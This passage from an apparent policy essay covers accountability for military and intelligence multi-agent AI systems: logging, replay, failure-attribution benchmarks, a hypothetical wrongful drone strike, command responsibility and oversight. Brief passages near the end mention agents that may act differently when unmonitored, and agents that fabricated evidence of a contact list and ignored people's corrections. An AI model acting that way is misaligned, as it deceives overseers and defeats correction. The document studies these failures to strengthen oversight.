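- who delegated each task to whom, and what authority came with it
- what each agent had in its files and memory, and which messages never reached it
- which versions of the model, instructions and tools ran
- which actions the checking software refused
- what the approving officer saw, for how long, and which original records the officer could have opened

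The trace also has to include any text that describes the situation to other agents. In an example from Davidovic, one part of a system writes that it is tracking trucks in an off-grid area and passes this description on. Another part then decides that a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38 belong to the same vehicle. If the description is wrong, every later judgement that relies on it may be wrong too.

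In a decentralised group, each agent keeps its own log, so no single machine holds the whole trace. The agents' clocks also drift apart. If drone 2's clock runs three seconds slow, its answer to drone 1 may appear in the logs before the question. If each message carries a fingerprint of the previous one, as in the signed records described earlier, the order can be established without relying on clocks.

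Storage is a problem too. Suppose a drone takes one step a second, and each step's input and output fill 32 kilobytes. The drone then records about 115 megabytes an hour, while a link of 50 kilobits a second can carry at most 22.5 megabytes an hour. Most of the trace has to stay on board, and investigators lose it if the drone is shot down. The drone can still send the messages that led to an irreversible action before it takes that action.

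Supporters of military agents rightly point out that agents can keep every message, whereas staff officers settle many things in unrecorded conversations. But a complete record improves accountability only if the agents cannot alter it and someone independent can read it.

### What a replay can and cannot prove

In a replay, investigators restart the system from a recorded point, change a step and see whether the outcome changes. When Chen and colleagues added replays to their complete records, accuracy in finding the step that went wrong rose only from 30 to 33 per cent.

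Replaying an agent's recorded actions unchanged can still produce a different result. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded program code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a language model. Only 42 runs matched the originals. Another 26 matched once the researchers reset the random-number generator before every step. In four runs, the printed outputs and test results matched but the data stored by the apps did not. In another, the stored data also matched, but an identical password-reset request then changed the data differently because the random-number generators were in different states. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that investigators have reconstructed the whole situation.

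Replaying a real group also means running its language models again, and their answers vary. Investigators who correct one message therefore need to replay the group several times with the original message as well as with the corrected one. Suppose the group avoids a wrongful strike in 14 of 20 replays with the corrected message. If it also avoids the strike in 12 of 20 replays with the original, the result is weak evidence that the correction made a difference. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the related argument that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure has to run the alternative rather than just imagine it.

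A correction that prevents a failure does not necessarily show where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of failure diagnosis, credits any correction that works and notes that it may not address the earliest cause. For example, an officer could have prevented a strike by ordering a second look, even though the false report began elsewhere. A replay also cannot establish what that officer would have done with a better report. Investigators cannot replay the case at all if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the contract should require the supplier to keep every version that was in service.

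### How often software names the right step

The standard test for automatic attribution comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents, one built by hand and the rest generated by a program. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned failure into success. The work took the experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

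Having a language model read the whole log at once worked best for identifying the right agent, and succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases. Having it read the log step by step worked best for finding the right step, and succeeded in 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

The best methods of 2026 follow information from step to step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows how an error spread. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) separates the step that introduced an error from those that only carried it, and also looks for loops in which agents make no progress. Most of these researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues,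 2026) trains a program on the internal activity of a language model as the model reads the trace of the agents' steps.

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Generated groups among the 184 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Hand-built group among the 184 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
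| Jin and colleagues | Generated groups among the 184 | Not reported | 45.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Hand-built group among the 184 | Not reported | 33.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues, after training on similar cases | Planted errors | Not reported | 91.4% |

The high scores in the last two rows come from Who&When Pro, a test with deliberately planted errors. Even without a special method, GLM-5.2 found the planted step in about 70 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the step in only 18 per cent of the original 184 failures, where the errors had arisen by themselves. A military accident is more like those original failures, so investigators should expect software to find the exact step about half the time at best.

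That is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone, but it can shorten the search. On one part of TraceElephant, the method by Jin and colleagues included the right step in its top five suggestions in 78 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that, across many failures of one system, even their weak methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An office can use such a count to decide which agent to repair first.

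People also disagree about which step caused a failure, and some failures may have no single origin. The experts who labelled TraceElephant scored 0.72 for agreement on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is complete agreement.

### A sighting that loses its doubts

In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a vehicle half hidden by trees at a farm. Recognition software gives a 60 per cent chance that it is a missile launcher. Three agents relay the sighting to a duty officer.

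| Agent | What it passed on | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Camera agent | "Possible launcher at the farm, 06:10, 60 per cent" | Trees hid half the vehicle |
| Tracking agent | "Possible launcher at the farm, 06:10" | The 60 per cent |
| Options agent | "Launcher at the farm, 06:10. Strike possible until 06:30" | The word "possible" |

The officer's rules require a second look at any sighting with a score below 80 per cent. The officer sees no score and approves the strike at 06:21. The vehicle was a grain tanker, and two farm workers die.

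None of the three agents broke an instruction. The camera agent reported matches above 50 per cent with their scores, as instructed. The tracking agent filled in a form with fields for type, place and time. The options agent had to fit each option into one line. An auditor who compared each agent's output with its instructions would pass all three.

Investigators find the fault by comparing the messages with the original image. If the 60 per cent score is accurate, 40 of every 100 such sightings show something else, but the officer received a plain statement of fact. The record of software changes shows that an engineer removed the score field in March to save space on a slow radio link. Nobody told the people who wrote the officer's rules, which depended on the score.

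Correcting one message would not have saved the farm workers, because the officer would have ordered a second look only if the tracking agent and the options agent had both passed on everything they received. If the camera agent had mentioned the trees, the tracking agent would have dropped that remark, and if the tracking agent had kept the score, the options agent would have cut it. The officer would still have seen no score even if the options agent had kept the word "possible".

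Replaying one correction at a time misses failures that disappear only when two messages are repaired together. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built such failures in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, and single corrections solved none of them. Their method found every such pair with about half the replays of an exhaustive search. However, it covers only messages from agents working in parallel, so it would miss a relay in which each message leads to the next. For a relay, investigators would have to try every pair, which takes 7 replays for three messages and 821 for forty, before any repeats. They also need a complete record of which agents used which messages. When the researchers hid a tenth of those links, their method fully solved only 55 per cent of the cases, down from 100.

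Which agent is at fault also depends on how fault is defined. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, the camera agent is at fault if leaving out the trees counts as a mistake, because that was the earliest omission. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it didn't, so they would blame the options agent if it had the task of checking reports. An inquiry that uses software to identify the agent at fault should therefore state which rule the software follows. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more useful test for cases like this one, which requires models to give a reason and a better action for each step that contributed to the failure.

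### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

People are normally responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for machines that learn, because neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned that the weapon would make its own choices, or a commander who could not control those choices. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

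The farm strike better fits what the political scientist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 as "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. One engineer removed a field, someone else told the options agent to keep to one line, a tester used only clear images, and an officer approved a sentence without opening the picture. A responsibility gap arises when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but here several people could have. Each had reason to think that someone else was checking.

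Critics of the gap argument reply that people remain answerable for choosing, limiting and monitoring the system. A dog's owner can be answerable for a bite without having predicted which visitor the dog would bite. Likewise, nobody could have predicted the message about the farm, but anyone who had read the published tests knew that agents lose information when they relay it. On this view, the gap covers only failures of a kind that reasonable testing would not have revealed. The state must answer even for these, because international law makes it responsible for the acts of its armed forces whatever equipment they use.

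The reply has two weaknesses. Careless supervision is a lesser wrong than an unlawful killing, so five reprimands may not satisfy the families of the dead. Blame also tends to fall on whoever was closest to the event. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. The duty officer, who approved the strike based on one line of text, would be an easy target. The reply is convincing only if the force assigned each duty to a named person beforehand and gave that person the means to carry it out.

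Suppliers are harder to hold to account. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. A court might find it hard to decide what counts as a reasonably precise specification for an agent that chooses its own steps. An inspector should still ask for the supplier's written warnings.

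### What a commander has to know

Command responsibility is a rule of criminal law under which commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes without having ordered them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies it to military commanders who had effective control of their forces and failed to exercise it properly. Such commanders are liable only if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes.

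The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test of knowledge. It required that commanders had information available to them that gave them reason to investigate, and did not convict them merely for failing to seek such information. The United States has ratified neither the Rome Statute nor the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains a similar rule.

The rule is hard to apply to groups of agents because it covers crimes by subordinates. Software cannot commit a crime, and in the farm case no person meant to hit civilians. A court could still convict a commander who intended an unlawful attack or, under some tribunals' case law, one who recklessly accepted the risk of it, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime.

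It is also unclear what counts as a warning. Suppose a group of agents sends 50 target reports a week, and tests have shown that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. The commander can expect as many as one wrong report every two weeks, but cannot know which. In a unit of soldiers, warning signs such as earlier abuses or threats usually concern particular people. A group of agents may give no such sign if the fault appears only when certain messages combine. Richard and colleagues note that this kind of behaviour is hard to attribute to single components, so even after one failure the commander may not know what to correct.

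The farm strike would be a warning, however. If the same relay led to a second wrongful strike before anyone had read the traces of the first, the commander could hardly claim surprise. Commanders therefore need to know what the group has approval for, which failures the tests found, what has changed since and which serious incidents have occurred. A commander who cannot find this out should give the group less authority. Under the narrower test, staff who keep bad news from the commander also protect the commander from guilt. Regulations can remove this incentive to withhold bad news by requiring the staff to deliver incident reports and the commander to sign for them.

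### Oversight of secret intelligence systems

If the same relay concerns a person and leads to an arrest or a place on a watch list, there is no wreckage to investigate, and the person may never learn what the agents reported. Overseers therefore have to look for errors without waiting for a complaint.

US intelligence directives already require analysts to describe how credible their sources are, express uncertainty and distinguish information from judgement. A report that said only "launcher at the farm" would break all three rules. But the directive on citing sources covers finished reports, and the agents dropped the caveats about the farm sighting in messages to each other. An agency that uses agents should apply the same standards to every message that could support a report.

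People make this mistake too. In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee criticised the official estimate of Iraq's weapons for "layering", or building new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward their uncertainties. Agents can do this within seconds, but unlike analysts they can leave a record of where they dropped each uncertainty.

In the United States, inspectors general examine the agencies from inside the government, and the law requires agencies to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed". In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the use of intrusive powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the services. These bodies can see secret material, but they will learn little from a written policy about how a group of agents behaves. They need the traces, the record of changes and a copy of the system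 that their own technical staff can use to run replays. A supplier's trade secrets should not prevent this access, since the inspectors already handle more sensitive material.

Inspectors should draw a random sample of reports themselves. If 2 per cent of an agency's 10,000 reports have lost an important caveat, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That probability does not hold if the agency chooses the sample. A committee usually cannot publish what it finds in the traces, but it can publish how many reports inspectors checked, how many contained serious errors and how often an agency withdrew an agent's authority. Agencies may object that such figures reveal their capabilities, but yearly totals reveal little about them.

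### Agents that belong to different states

The relay is harder to repair if its agents belong to three allies. In August 2026, Australia's government published a Gradient Institute study of agents that interact across organisations. According to the summary in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share, not on their design or task. The table adds defence examples to the study's three tiers.

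| Who governs the agents | What each party can do | Defence example |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Inspect, change or stop every agent, require structured messages, mix models and return to an earlier state | A national drone team |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Control its own agents, and rely on agreements for joint monitoring, shared identities, testing duties and automatic halts | A coalition |
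| Nobody | Restrict its own agents tightly, or deal only with agents that meet voluntary standards | An analyst agent that deals with unknown agents online |

Suppose country A owns the camera agent, country B the tracking agent, and country C the options agent and the weapon. Only B can restore the missing score, and only C can refuse to strike without one. After the strike, C holds only its own part of the trace. A may refuse to release the image because it would reveal how good the camera is. So the allies have to agree beforehand which fields every message must contain, how long each country keeps its traces, and who may read all the traces in an inquiry. They could appoint a joint investigator whom all three have cleared.

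C faces the greatest risk from a bad relay because it is responsible for its own strike. A and B would generally share legal responsibility only if they knowingly helped with an unlawful act, and neither knew what C would do with the sighting. C can protect itself without anyone's agreement by having its software reject any report that doesn't include both a score and a source.

Allies may also have different interests. For example, one may prefer not to admit that its sensors are unreliable. The study recommends that participants share monitoring data, because a harmful pattern may be visible only in the combined data from all the agents. It also suggests testing whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them.

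Where nobody governs the agents, one adversary can pose as many different agents. An analyst agent might receive the same sighting from four accounts and count it as coming from four sources, although one person runs all the accounts. Shared identity systems could expose this, but they are not yet widely established.

False beliefs can spread even within one organisation. In a public experiment described in the study, an agent invented a contact list, and another created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that someone had damaged a real list. They all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. The agents in the farm case removed doubts, but these agents supplied evidence for something false, so investigators have to check what agents added to a report as well as what they left out.

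The study lists controls and who can apply them. The published summary gives no measurements of how well they work, and its examples come mostly from business, but an ally can still use the list to find duties that nobody has accepted. The last table is a similar list for the people around a military or intelligence group, and it includes the records an inspector could demand from each.

| Role | Answers for | Records to demand |
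|---|---|---|
| Commander | Choosing the task, setting the limits and acting on warnings | Signed approval, list of known failures, incident reports with dates of receipt |
| Office that set up the group | Access to information, message formats, permissions and every later change | Record of changes with names and reasons, current permissions, list of where each agent runs |
| Test team | Testing the whole group under realistic conditions | Scenarios, number of runs, failures found, conditions not covered |
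| Approving officer | Judging each request on the evidence available | Copy of the screen, time taken, original records opened, requests rejected |
| Supervisor on duty | Noticing faults and stopping the group | Alerts and responses, results of stop drills, handover notes |
| Supplier | Warning of known weaknesses and announcing changes | Written warnings, model versions with dates, agreement to keep old versions |
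| Head of the intelligence unit | Sources and doubts in every report | Reports with their original sources, messages between agents, corrections issued |
| Allied state | Its own agents and the accuracy of what it passes on | Sharing agreement, its part of the trace, test results it disclosed |
| Inspector or legislative committee | Independent checks and follow-up | Method of sampling, access refused, recommendations and the agency's replies |
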